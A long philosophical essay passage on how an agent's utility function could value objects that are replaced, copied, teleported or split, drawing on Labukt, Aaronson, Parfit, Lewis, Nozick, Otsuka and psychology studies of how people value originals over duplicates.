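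The remaining factor is how fast the original molecules disappear. Labukt imagines two versions of an infection whose only symptom is hunger. Half of the remaining original molecules disappear every 10 days for 20 days in one version, and every 2 days for 4 days in the other. Both leave a quarter of the original molecules, and he sees no reason to hope for the slower version. Jeff McMahan, whom Labukt discusses, thinks speed does matter. But McMahan has to accept a range of speeds for which there is no fact about whether you should have egoistic concern, and Labukt finds no plausible place for that range to begin or end.

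Most neurons last for most of a person's life, but their molecules are replaced much sooner. Labukt cites a study in which the human brain replaced about 0.15 per cent of its proteins per hour, which gives a half-life of about 20 days, compared with about 10 days in mice and rats. Some molecules last longer, and he allows that the ones that matter may have a half-life of up to a few months. With a half-life of three months, a sixteenth of the original molecules would remain after a year.

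Labukt claims only that his conclusion is a serious possibility. He suspects that people dismiss it partly because they assume that the way their bodies normally work can't be bad for them. To test this, he imagines humanoids whose bodies never replace any matter. They discover a treatment that would make their bodies work like ours and improve their health in old age. He expects their philosophers to worry about replacing matter much more than we do, and asks whether they would clearly be wrong.

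Someone might reply that if particles have no identity, the body never really replaces anything. *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* makes this argument in a long-running mailing-list debate about whether an exact physical replica of a person would be the same person. It argues that personal identity can't depend on particular atoms, because atoms have no individual identity, and that information is what continues.

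This doesn't answer Labukt, whose argument is about molecules. A protein is large enough to have an approximate track, and so are the fragments that remain when the body breaks it down. Biologists can measure how quickly the body replaces its proteins by supplying an amino acid (a building block of proteins) that contains a rare isotope, then tracking how quickly the isotope appears in the proteins. This requires counting atoms of each kind, but doesn't require any atom to have a hidden identity. The molecules in Labukt's machine also travel by a definite route from a heap of matter in the next bed to your body, unlike two helium atoms teleported into each other's places.

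Quantum physics limits how far Labukt's argument can extend. He moves from large pieces to single molecules, but the argument can't continue to single electrons, because replacing an electron in a molecule with another in the same state makes no difference. Concern for "the same matter" therefore has to stop at some scale, and one can ask why sameness should matter at that scale if it means nothing below it. Labukt could answer that many things people care about, such as health, are also approximate.

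A better objection is to agree with Labukt about the replica, but for a different reason. Perhaps you care about the original because its body has a continuous track, which the replica's lacks. Metabolism doesn't break that track, so it need not weaken your egoistic reasons. Labukt can still ask how large a sudden replacement has to be before the track breaks. There may be no sharp answer, but the same is true for an owner who has a stone repaired.

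For a designer, the practical lesson is to avoid writing "the same matter" into an instruction to protect a person. Suppose an agent valued someone's life in proportion to how much of their original brain protein remained, with a half-life of 20 days. A life worth 1 today would be worth ½ after 20 days and ⅛ after 60. Hardly anyone who asked an agent to look after a relative would mean this. (The utility function is invented.)

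### What isotopes can show about the past

An agent that has lost sight of an object can sometimes learn about the object's past from its material. For example, lead white, a common pigment in old paintings, contains several isotopes of lead, which are lead atoms with different numbers of neutrons. Their proportions vary between ore deposits because uranium and thorium in the rock slowly decay into some of them. A chemist can compare the proportions in a flake of paint with those in ore from known mines.

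Lead can also show the pigment's age. The radioactive isotope lead-210 has a half-life of about 22 years. In the ore, decaying radium keeps replacing it, but smelting removes most of the radium, leaving more lead-210 than the remaining radium can replace. This excess decays, and after 350 years only about one part in 50,000 of it would remain. A large excess in a supposedly seventeenth-century painting is therefore strong evidence that the paint is modern.

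These tests count atoms of each kind, so they work just as well in a world model where atoms have no identity. But they show only where and when the material originated. They can't establish which canvas the painter worked on, because a forger may have used old lead.

How much a match proves depends on how the replica was made. Suppose there are two canvases, one original and one replica, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the original. The original is certain to have the right isotope ratio, and a replica has a 2 per cent chance of having it. If the agent tests one canvas and it matches, the probability that it is the original rises to 1/(1 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. If the painter's assistant made the replica with paint from the same jar, both canvases will match and the probability stays at 50 per cent. (These numbers are also invented.)

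Aaronson (2013) argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that there can be a fact about an object's past even when no trace of it remains. He defines a "macrofact" as one that a measuring device could have recorded without significantly disturbing the system, whether or not any device was there. His example is whether a Stegosaurus kicked a particular rock 150 million years ago, which has a right answer even if nobody could now work it out from the quantum state of the entire solar system. A photon's polarisation can instead be a "microfact", which nobody could have learned without the risk of changing it.

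Even if every trace of what the cleaner did has disappeared, there is still a fact about which stone arrived on day 1, so the curator's track-based function still applies. But the curator can no longer improve on its guess or check afterwards whether it succeeded.

Aaronson admits he can't draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. He leans towards saying that an event becomes a macrofact once information about it is travelling outwards at the speed of light and nobody can ever gather it up again. On this definition, if a perfect mirror surrounded the solar system, there would be no macrofacts inside. The definition is neat, but it has a serious drawback, because whether the stones had tracks would depend on what eventually happened to the light that left them.

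### Copying and teleporting a quantum state

The replica in the storeroom matches the original in every relevant property. The no-cloning theorem of quantum theory does not rule out such replicas. It rules out only a physical process that can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state and leave the source intact, and its short proof makes this limit clear.

Take a photon whose polarisation is αH + βV, where H is horizontal, V is vertical, and α and β are unknown amplitudes. Suppose a machine copies horizontal and vertical photons perfectly, so that H becomes HH and V becomes VV. Quantum processes are linear, which means that a combination of inputs gives the same combination of outputs. The machine must therefore turn αH + βV into

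αHH + βVV

Two separate copies of the original photon would instead be

(αH + βV)(αH + βV) = α²HH + αβHV + αβVH + β²VV

These agree only if α or β is zero. With equal amplitudes, for example, testing the machine's two photons for horizontal or vertical polarisation always gives the same result for both. Two true copies would give different results half the time.

The word "unknown" is essential because, as Aaronson points out, someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. Measuring one photon can't reveal how it was prepared, because the measurement gives a single yes-or-no result and changes the state. An unknown state can still be copied imperfectly. The best machine that copies all polarisations equally well makes two copies, each of which would pass a test for the original state five times out of six.

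Quantum teleportation can move an unknown state without copying it. The sender and receiver first share a pair of photons in the joint state (HH + VV)/√2. The sender then makes a joint measurement on the unknown photon and their half of the pair. There are four equally likely results, none of which reveals anything about α or β. Each leaves the receiver's photon in a different state:

| Sender's result | Receiver's photon | What the receiver does |
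|---|---|---|
| 1 | αH + βV | Nothing |
| 2 | αH − βV | Reverses the sign of V |
| 3 | αV + βH | Swaps H and V |
| 4 | αV − βH | Swaps H and V, then reverses the sign of V |

The sender reports the result by an ordinary message, and the receiver makes the correction. The receiver's photon is now in the state αH + βV. The sender's two photons are in one of four standard joint states that don't depend on α or β, so the sender no longer has the original state. This has to happen, because otherwise teleportation would clone the state.

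Whether the receiver now has the original photon depends on what the owner values. An owner who wanted a continuous track has lost it, because no photon travelled from sender to receiver, but one who wanted the state has it back, in only one place. An unknown quantum state can never have two exact successors, so fission is not a problem for a utility function that follows such a state.

The theorem still allows someone to copy a painting's visible structure to any precision that a viewer or a microscope could use. A copyist needs only the positions of the pigments and the shape of the brushstrokes, and can measure both repeatedly without damaging the painting. Copying these doesn't require the quantum state of every atom. The theorem also allows perfect copies of a text or a computer file.

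Objects that do rely on the no-cloning theorem may become possible. Stephen Wiesner proposed quantum money, which a bank could verify but nobody could counterfeit. It was not practical when Aaronson wrote in 2013, because the quantum states were too fragile to store for long. Even if a quantum certificate for a painting worked, it would prove only that the certificate was genuine, so someone would still have to keep it with the right painting.

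### Could an uncopyable state make a person the original?

Aaronson considers whether people, unlike paintings, might depend on details that nobody can copy. If a machine could scan your brain and rebuild you on Mars, you would have to ask what should happen to the version on Earth, and whether deleting a spare backup would be murder. These questions don't arise if the details that make you who you are include unknown quantum states, because nobody could then copy you, and teleporting you would unavoidably destroy the version on Earth.

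Aaronson develops this into what he calls the freebit picture. A freebit is a two-state quantum system that no observer could predict, even by giving probabilities. Its unpredictability goes back to the beginning of the universe, with no large-scale event along the way that an observer could have measured instead. Such a system might affect whether a channel in a nerve cell opens, and the brain might amplify that small difference into a decision. Aaronson says this would have to happen fairly quickly, and that ten seconds would be acceptable but a year would make the connection absurd.

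He remains sceptical of the picture. He also warns that the puzzles about copies are not evidence that people can't be copied, since copying could be possible even if it creates problems for philosophers.

In the objection he takes most seriously, a computer program converses as well as a person but is completely predictable. The program is then connected to a box across the room and uses the movements of a gerbil inside it to choose between options that seem equally good. If the gerbil's movements depend on freebits, the whole system is now unpredictable in the required sense. But it seems ridiculous that the gerbil should make the program free, and that the program should lose this freedom when someone unplugs the box. Freebits in a brain might be just as irrelevant to the person's thinking.

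Aaronson answers that one can replace the gerbil without changing the program, but it may be impossible to separate a brain's unpredictable part from the part that thinks. He concedes that this depends on facts nobody knew when he wrote. The smallest details that matter to thought may be many times larger than those the no-cloning theorem protects from copying. If so, a fine enough scanner could record everything relevant about a person, and the details it couldn't copy would matter no more than the gerbil.

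Even if he is right about brains, an original can't be worth keeping just because it is uncopyable. The day-1 stone has a microscopic state that nobody can copy exactly, but so does the replica beside it. Both states change constantly as air and heat disturb the stones, and measuring them in full would change them further. The curator therefore can't use them to recognise the day-1 stone in the morning, and still has to know where it went overnight.

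## Choosing a rule for objects that split or are duplicated

When a machine cuts the day-1 stone, A, in half and completes each half with new material, the curator needs a successor rule to decide what the finished stones, B and C, are worth. Philosophers' answers to similar cases suggest several rules, and the values of B and C depend heavily on which one the curator uses.

### Why the original cannot be both

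A cannot be both B and C, because identity is transitive and B and C are different stones. Nor can A be only one of them, because the halves are the same size and the machine treated them the same way. But perhaps A is B and C together, as a broken plate is still one plate. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit compares this idea to the Pope's crown, which consists of three crowns, although he rejects it for people. An owner might accept it for a stone. The curator still wouldn't know what to do when there is room for only one half, because saving half of a scattered object is not clearly a success or a failure.

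Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem using people. In a paper of 1956–7, Bernard Williams imagined that a man, Charles, wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. Williams concluded that the right memories are not enough to make Charles Fawkes, because the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert at the same time. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, since they would then be the same man, and neither has the better claim. Williams held that his conclusion applies even if nothing happens to Robert.

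Charles has no physical connection to Fawkes. David Wiggins described a case with such a connection in 1967, and Derek Parfit made it famous. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* (Otsuka 2017) presents it in three steps. First, surgeons move your whole cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, into your identical twin's empty skull and destroy the rest of your body. Most people would say that you wake up in your twin's body. Now suppose the surgeons destroy one half of the cerebrum and transplant only the other. If one half works as well as the whole, you should survive this too. Finally, suppose you are one of identical triplets and each of your siblings receives one half. Two people wake up, called Lefty and Righty, and each is related to you just as the survivor of a single transplant would be.

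Thomas Hobbes's version of the ship of Theseus is less symmetrical. Sailors replace the ship's planks one at a time until none of the old ones is left, and someone reassembles the old planks in the same order. This leaves two ships, one with a continuous track and the other with the original wood. An owner who has decided whether the track or the wood matters can choose between them, but no such decision would help with B and C.

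The case of a perfect replica beside an intact original is easier still. The day-1 stone was already on the left shelf and stayed there when the replica arrived on day 2, so the replica was never a candidate for being that stone, however similar it looked. The curator only needs to track the stone, and doesn't need a successor rule until something happens to the stone itself.

### If the split ends the original

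Otsuka himself thinks that you cease to exist at midnight, when the surgeons operate, and two new people begin. He points out that we describe a dividing amoeba the same way. Wiggins and Williams are also associated with the view that identity cannot survive branching.

The simplest successor rule based on this view is a no-branching rule, under which a single successor inherits the original's full value, but two or more inherit nothing. This rule goes beyond what the philosophers claimed, since they were writing about identity, not value. Otsuka even denies that ceasing to exist when you have two or more successors is a loss to you.

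Under the no-branching rule, the value of one stone can depend on events far away. Suppose the machine has finished B, and a technician in another building is about to finish C. If the technician drops the half-stone and it shatters, B is worth as much as A was. If the technician succeeds, B is worth nothing, although B is exactly the same either way.

*Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (Gustafsson and Kosonen 2022) sets out Parfit's argument against this result for people. It is better for you if only Lefty's transplant succeeds than if both fail, so your relation to Lefty must contain whatever matters in survival. That relation is the same when Righty's transplant also succeeds, so if its importance depends only on the relation itself, it still contains what matters.

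We could avoid the dependence on C by denying that half of the original is ever enough for it to survive. B would then be worth nothing whatever the technician did. Otsuka notes that Wiggins doubted whether a person survives even the transplant of a single half. But under the same rule, a museum would lose a statue whenever it broke in two and a restorer rebuilt it from one half.

The no-branching rule also creates a bad incentive. If an agent sees that the machine is about to complete both halves, it has a reason to smash one of them first.

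### The closest continuer

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposes that a later object is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough and more closely than anything else does. If two objects tie for closest, neither is the original.

Nozick accepted the dependence and tried to make it seem natural with an example about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose a few members keep meeting in Istanbul and believe the others are dead. They seem to be the Vienna Circle. But if they later learn that a larger group has been meeting in America, they may conclude that they were only an offshoot.

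This is plausible for a club, but less so for a ship in a museum. Suppose the owner cares mainly about the original wood, but would accept a ship with a continuous track if the old planks were lost. The museum's ship is then the original while the planks lie in a heap, but stops being the original when someone on another continent assembles them, and the museum may not find out for years.

As a successor rule, the theory gives all the value to the closest continuer and none to the others. Nozick's theory is about identity, so setting the value at zero in a tie is an addition to it. Suppose the designer measures closeness by the share of A's material in each stone. If B has 51 per cent and C has 49, B gets all the value. If the shares are reversed, C gets it all, and if each has 50 per cent, neither gets any. An agent could therefore save the full value of a stone by knocking a few grains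 off one half before the machine completes it, even though this leaves less of A's material in the resulting stones.

### Two stones all along

David Lewis tried to keep identity without letting a later event destroy anything. He thought of a person as a series of stages, which Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, describes as physical objects that walk, talk and think as a person does but exist only briefly. Stages belong to the same person if they are mentally continuous and connected, which Lewis and Parfit call the R-relation. A person is the largest collection of stages in which each has this relation to all the others. Lefty's stages are not R-related to Righty's, so a case of fission involves two people, who share their early stages. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share a stretch before a fork.

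In the storeroom example, this means that two stones, B and C, sat on the left shelf from day 1, made of the same matter and in the same place. Since they were always distinct, the transitivity argument does not apply. Lewis can still say that there was one stone on the shelf, because we ordinarily count things that share their present stage as one.

Parfit finds it odd that Lewis calls the patient two people even before the operation. At that point the patient is just like any other single person, and Lewis counts two only because of what will happen later. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945.

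Parfit also has a more damaging objection. Lewis wanted to show that common sense is right to care about identity and that Parfit is right to care about the R-relation, because the two always coincide. Suppose that one of the overlapping people, C₁, dies soon after the split and the other, C₂, lives for many years. Before the split, C₁'s present stage is R-related to stages in the distant future, so if the R-relation is what matters, C₁ has what matters in survival. But those future stages all belong to C₂, who Parfit says is the wrong person.

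Lewis replies that C₁ could not have wanted C₁'s own survival in particular. Before the split, the two people share every stage and so share every thought, and one thought cannot be a selfish wish on behalf of C₁ and also one on behalf of C₂. The nearest they can come is a wish about "us", either a weak wish that at least one of us survives or a strong wish that all of us do. When C₁ dies, the strong wish is not satisfied, even for C₂, who plainly has what people want from survival. Lewis therefore thinks the weak wish is the important one.

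He tests this with an insurance scheme from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. If you would be fairly satisfied with the scheme, or if only the new body bothers you, then your wish to survive is mainly the weak one.

Lewis's reply suggests an at-least-one rule, under which the full value remains as long as at least one successor exists. But his argument works less well for stones than for people, because it depends on two people sharing one mind, and the owner of the day-1 stone is not part of either stone. Before the machine starts, she can ask for "the stone that will end up on the left", and she can want both stones. If she adopts the at-least-one rule, it should be because she likes its results.

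Jacob Ross argues that no account of what happens to the original person makes fission fit everyday moral thinking. Noonan rejects that claim in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

### Successors without identity

Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, also believes in stages but thinks that ordinary things are single stages, not collections of them. "This stone was here on day 1" means that the stone has an earlier counterpart that was here then, where a counterpart is another stage with the right connection to this one. A stage can have two later counterparts, so it can be true of both B and C that they arrived on day 1. It doesn't follow that B is C, because being a counterpart is not identity.

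Sider's theory makes the curator's instruction easy to interpret, but both stones fit the description "the stone that someone brought in on day 1". One could then give each stone the full value, which is a per-successor rule. The theory is about what makes such descriptions true and doesn't settle how much anything is worth. Otsuka objects that the theory makes it hard to say that you were one person who existed at several times before the split.

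Parfit argues that what matters in survival is the R-relation rather than identity, and that you have this relation to both Lefty and Righty. It can hold between you and two people without contradiction because, as Parfit (1993) explains, psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction in time. A chain of memories and intentions can run from you to Lefty or to Righty, but a chain from Lefty to Righty would have to go back through you.

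The R-relation has two parts, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, each strong enough. Connectedness, unlike identity, comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer links, so Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about your own distant future, when fewer of your present hopes and loves will remain.

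A designer could apply Parfit's idea to objects by letting each successor inherit the original's value in proportion to how much of the original it keeps. Parfit was writing about people, and a stone has no memories, so the designer would have to choose another measure, such as material or visible structure. The same kind of rule could convert the partial identity of two colliding electrons into a value.

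Lewis thought that nobody could credibly deny the importance of identity, so a change of view like Parfit's may look drastic. A reader commenting on Kaj_Sotala's *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (2013) describes it as more like an ontology shift, in which you redefine the terms in your utility function and most of your choices stay the same. That seems right for most of life, since people do not divide, but in cases of fission your choice depends on how you redefine those terms.

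### Becoming something and being replaced by it

On Parfit's account, a replica of you could matter as much as Lefty does. Otsuka disagrees. He imagines a machine that scans and vaporises his body, then builds two replicas from different matter. He would dread being vaporised, but not the torture of a replica afterwards. If the replica were going to spend the evening with a film star he had always adored, he would feel envy rather than anticipation.

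His explanation is that in fission you become each of the two later people, while in replication they only replace you. He uses "become" for a substantial change, in which one thing stops existing and new things form from its parts, as when a drop of water divides. You can become somebody else only if a part of you continues as a part of them, as half of your brain does in Lefty. No part of you continues in a replica.

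Supporters of the psychological account ask why it should matter whether a memory is carried by nerve cells or by a machine's wires. Otsuka answers that we think of ourselves as things, not processes, and that his account fits more of our reactions. Most people would dread being in pain after an operation that erased all their memories and changed their character, even though almost no psychological connection would remain. His account permits this dread because the brain continues to exist. The argument will not persuade anyone who lacks these reactions, and Otsuka acknowledges that Parfit meant to revise them.

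Otsuka doesn't think that becoming something always gives you reason to anticipate what will happen to it. You would have no such reason if an artist made a sculpture from your corpse, or if a machine took your frozen body apart atom by atom and built a replica from those atoms. For you to have this kind of concern for both Lefty and Righty, the two people who result when you split, each must receive a part of your mind that could already support a person by itself before the split.

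In the curator's case, Otsuka's distinction helps to decide which objects can inherit A's value. B and C each contain half of A, so both qualify. The replica contains nothing of A, so it inherits nothing even if A is destroyed. The designer still has to say how much of A must continue and whether the value passes down a chain. If the machine goes on to cut and complete B and C, then the stones made from them, and so on for ten rounds in all, there will be 1,024 stones, each with about a thousandth of A's material. Otsuka largely sets aside the question of how to treat people separated by several such changes.

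### Five rules compared

Suppose A was worth 10. In the "unequal" case in the next table, one object keeps 70 per cent of A's material and the other keeps 30 per cent, and both count as successors. The rules determine which successors inherit at the moment of the split. The values are illustrative and follow from the rules' definitions.

| Successor rule | One successor | Two equal successors | Two unequal successors | Two equal successors, after the loss of one |
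|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-branching: only a lone successor inherits | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest-continuer: the closest inherits everything, unless there is a tie | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared-weight: successors divide the value in proportion to what they keep | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 5 |
| Per-successor: each inherits the full value | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 |
| At-least-one: the full value remains while any successor does | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

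If the agent instead compared the candidates again after every loss, the closest-continuer rule would give 10 in the last column. The agent could then raise the value from 0 to 10 by crushing either stone.

An owner might reasonably want splitting to leave total value unchanged, the loss of one of two successors to count as a loss, and a survivor's value not to depend on whether there was ever another. No rule can satisfy all three. If splitting leaves total value unchanged, two equal successors are together worth 10, the same as a lone stone. If a survivor's value doesn't depend on whether there was ever another, the stone that remains after one is lost is also worth 10, so the loss doesn't reduce the total value, as the second condition requires it to.

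Each of the last three rules in the table gives up one of these wishes. With shared weights, B is worth 10 if the technician drops the other half before completing it as C, but only 5 if C is completed and someone breaks it a minute later. Under the at-least-one rule, losing C does not lower utility while B survives. The per-successor rule rewards splitting.

### A reward for endless copying

Under the per-successor rule, the ten rounds of cutting would raise the total value from 10 to 10,240. An agent with this rule would want to keep the machine running and might neglect everything else in the museum.

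The reward for cutting can remain even if every cut does damage. If each new stone is worth 60 per cent as much as the one it came from, cutting a stone worth 10 produces two worth 6 each, which raises the total to 12. After ten rounds of cutting every stone, the total is about 62, although each of the 1,024 stones is worth only about 0.06.

*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan, 2015) describes a similar problem for people. A dying patient has one happy week left, and the hospital has a machine that can divide patients. The resulting people live no longer than the patient would have and suffer chronic pain, but each life as a whole is still more than half as good as it would have been without the division. Anyone who wants the greatest total well-being for people must send the patient through the machine, then send the resulting people through again, for as long as the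 total keeps rising.

Briggs and Nolan mainly target the combination of this kind of ethics with Lewis's overlapping people, for whom the effects begin before any split. Six people are sharing a six-slice pie. A first slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six will split into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred overlapping people are already there in that person's place. If the other five give up their slices to them, the five lose 160 units in total, while the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100. The combined view therefore implies that the five should go without pie, even if everyone will have forgotten the pie by the time of the split.

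Average well-being favours the same person. On these utilities it rises from 32 to 60 among the 105 people. (Briggs and Nolan give 16 and 29.52, which don't follow from their own figures, but the verdict is the same.)

Lewis's definition can also produce many people without any split. He imagined Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes so much that his stages are R-related only if they are less than 137 years apart. Every 137-year stretch of his life is then a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people are present on his 300th birthday, and a rule that counts each of them would let a small gift to him outweigh any burden on two ordinary people. A ship whose planks are all slowly replaced could become infinitely many ships in the same way. This is a good reason not to use a rule that counts each overlapping object separately.

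Briggs and Nolan consider whether it would help to use Lewis's everyday way of counting, by which there are only six people at the table. They object that it measures well-being only at a particular time, while a moral theory has to cover all times. Their more promising proposal is to add up the well-being of stages instead of people. A shared stage then counts once, and the person with the appointment gets one slice. A designer could similarly count stone-days, so that A earns 1 for each day before the split, and B and C each earn 1 per day after it. This removes the bonus before the split, but the utility function still rewards splitting.

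### Are two successors better than one?

It may be right to assign some extra value to a second successor. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that if Lefty and Righty would both have good lives, you are better off if both transplants succeed than if only one does. In one case, only Lefty survives and lives for 40 years. If Righty also survives and lives for 20 good years, your relation to Lefty is unchanged, and you gain a relation to Righty that would have been good for you on its own. This outcome should be at least as good for you as the one in which only Lefty survives. It should be better still if Righty lives for 40 years instead of 20.

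The argument counts against a form of shared weighting that they call the Prudential Average View, on which splitting is worth as much to you as an even chance of becoming either person. Measured in years of life, Lefty alone would be worth 40. Adding Righty for 20 years would lower the value to 30, as though those good years had harmed you. Increasing them to 40 would only bring the value back to where it started. (The figures apply the view to their example.)

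An owner of objects can more easily resist the conclusion. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that the value of your relation to Lefty doesn't depend on who else exists. That is plausible for a person's survival, but a museum may value its stone partly because there is only one. If so, the arrival of C makes B less valuable to the museum.

They also point out that their argument doesn't require simple addition, because the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. To illustrate with a rule that isn't theirs, a designer could make the first successor worth 10, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Two successors would be worth 15, and the total would stay below 20 however many there were. Losing one of two would reduce the total by 5, and a lone survivor would be worth 10 whatever had happened to the others. An agent would still gain 5 by cutting an intact stone in two,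 so the designer should also forbid it to cause splits, or penalize each split by more than 5.

### The price of indifference to one loss

The at-least-one rule gives an agent no incentive to make copies for their own sake. It also fits an intuition in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, which imagines 100 identical simulations of our world running in step. The post favours keeping one simulation for certain over a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

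If each copy is worth 10 and the choice is between one certain copy and a 1% chance of all 100, both options are worth 10 under the per-successor rule, since the gamble's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000. Shared weights also make the options equal, at 0.1 each. Under the at-least-one rule, the certain copy is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 0.1.

Some readers suggested that the author was simply avoiding risk. Another answered that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone who avoids risks with copies must also explain why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth. If another company is already keeping 50 more copies safe, as in a further reply, the choice between certainty and the gamble seems much less important.

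With those 50 copies safe, the at-least-one rule makes every other copy worthless. The same could happen to the stones. Suppose B is in Paris and C is in Tokyo, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost this year. The expected value is 9.9 out of 10, so making C safe is worth only 0.1. If B were already safe, protecting C would be worth nothing. If two curators each relied on the other's stone to survive, they could easily lose both.

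The many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory makes this worse. If every possible outcome occurs in some branch, the stone will nearly always survive in one of them, and an agent that counted all the branches would have almost no reason to look after the stone in this one. The per-successor rule also has trouble here, since it rewards any event that multiplies branches. Shared weights work well if each branch's weight is its ordinary quantum probability, because the agent then makes the same choices as one that believes in a single world. A designer may therefore want shared weights for quantum branches even if the owner prefers another rule for stones.

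To choose a rule for ordinary splits, the designer can ask the owner whether two successors would be better than one, worse or just as good. If two would be worse, the owner's view is closer to the no-branching or closest-continuer rule, and the designer should tell them about the technician in the other building. If two would be better, the designer should ask whether a hundredth successor would add as much as the second. If two would be just as good, the designer should ask whether breaking one of them would matter, and can use shared weights if it would or the at-least-one rule if it wouldn't. The answers may vary by object. Someone with two copies of a family recipe might not mind losing one, but could feel very differently about two halves of a painting, each completed by a restorer.

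## What people count as the original

When an object divides, as the day-1 stone did, a designer can choose a successor rule by asking the owner. If the owner has died, or is a museum that acts for a whole city, the designer needs evidence about what people in general mean by "the original". Psychologists and philosophers have collected some by asking people about copies, repairs and splits. The answers help to show whether people identify the original by its matter, its continuous history, its contact with a particular maker or owner, or its form.

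### Toys and goblets in a copying machine

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged 3 to 6 a machine that seemed to copy any object. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains that the machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching object. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom report that children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. According to Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017), four of the strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object, and 13 of the 18 who agreed refused the substitute.

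The comparison with a favourite toy matters because a child who merely distrusted the machine should have been just as wary of letting it copy the toy. But the blanket that went into the cabinet had both the original matter and the original history, so the result doesn't show which of these the children cared about.

In the second study, 6-year-olds heard that a metal goblet was special, either because it was silver or because it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet more than its copy. Contact with the Queen could therefore give a goblet value that a copy with the same form and metal lacked.

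These experiments suggest that track-based preferences begin early, but they don't test a successor rule, because the original was still there.

### Paintings, sweaters and moon rocks

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) asked why adults value original artworks more than identical duplicates. In five experiments, participants read about an object (a painting or a piece of furniture, depending on the experiment) and its duplicate, with varying accounts of how the two came to exist. *The Psychologist* describes one experiment in which 180 people considered two matching paintings of a covered bridge. They thought less of the second if its artist had copied the first than if the likeness was a coincidence.

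Newman and Bloom explain the preference for originals partly by the creative act and partly by contagion, the belief that an object takes on some of the essence of a person who touches it, here its maker. Both explanations refer to the object's past. But an original is usually also the only one of its kind, and *The Vanity of Small Differences* examines whether people who prefer originals care about this rarity or about the object's history. A designer should separate the two, because a second successor makes an object less rare without changing its past.

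*The Mind in the Object* proposes instead that people value some objects as human expression in material form. Its experiments varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made, and whether a person or software had supplied its content. Neither touch, uniqueness nor creative performance explained the results. If this is right, an owner might accept a print from an artist's own digital file, even though the artist never touched the paper. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* (2026) applies the contagion account to AI-generated art, and argues that it seems less authentic because it lacks the trace of a human hand and intention.

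Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, measured how much of an object's value a duplicate keeps. They asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that could copy anything exactly. Each person saw one object in Pod A and an identical one in Pod B. The object was a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. The painting had a market value of $1 million, and the others $10,000 each. Participants estimated what the original and the duplicate were worth. They also answered "How much would you like to own this item?" and "Does this item belong in a museum?" Gjersoe and colleagues averaged the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

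| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Among the Indian participants, the difference for the sweater was small enough to be due to chance. They may not have cared about an American president, so Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 new participants and a sweater that had belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian participants valued the original sweater more than the copy, but the gap was again larger among Americans, as it was for the painting. The countries showed no such difference for the bone or the rock.

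Contact with a particular person therefore can't be the whole explanation. People prefer a real moon rock even if nobody famous has touched it, which suggests that they also care about where an object has been. An object's form matters a good deal too. The copy of Kennedy's sweater scored about 36 per cent as high as the original among Americans and 82 per cent as high among Indians (calculated from the averages). A utility function that gave a perfect replica no value would not match either group's answers.

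### Remaking something that has decayed

In the copying-machine experiments the original survives, but George Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith studied cases where it doesn't. According to Yale Daily News, 37 participants in their first experiment read about a man who made an object by pouring plastic into a mould he had made. The object later began to deteriorate, so he had to make it again from the same mould. Some participants learned that the object was a tool and others that it was art.

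This one word reversed the usual answer, according to The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to 'Art'*. People tended to think that the new tool was the same object as the old one, but that the new sculpture was not. Similarity of form was enough for the tool, but people wanted something more for the sculpture, even though it had come out of the same mould. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* adds that participants were more willing to accept a duplicate artwork as a continuation of the original if the artist had made the duplicate himself, and suggests that people still believe the artist's hand matters.

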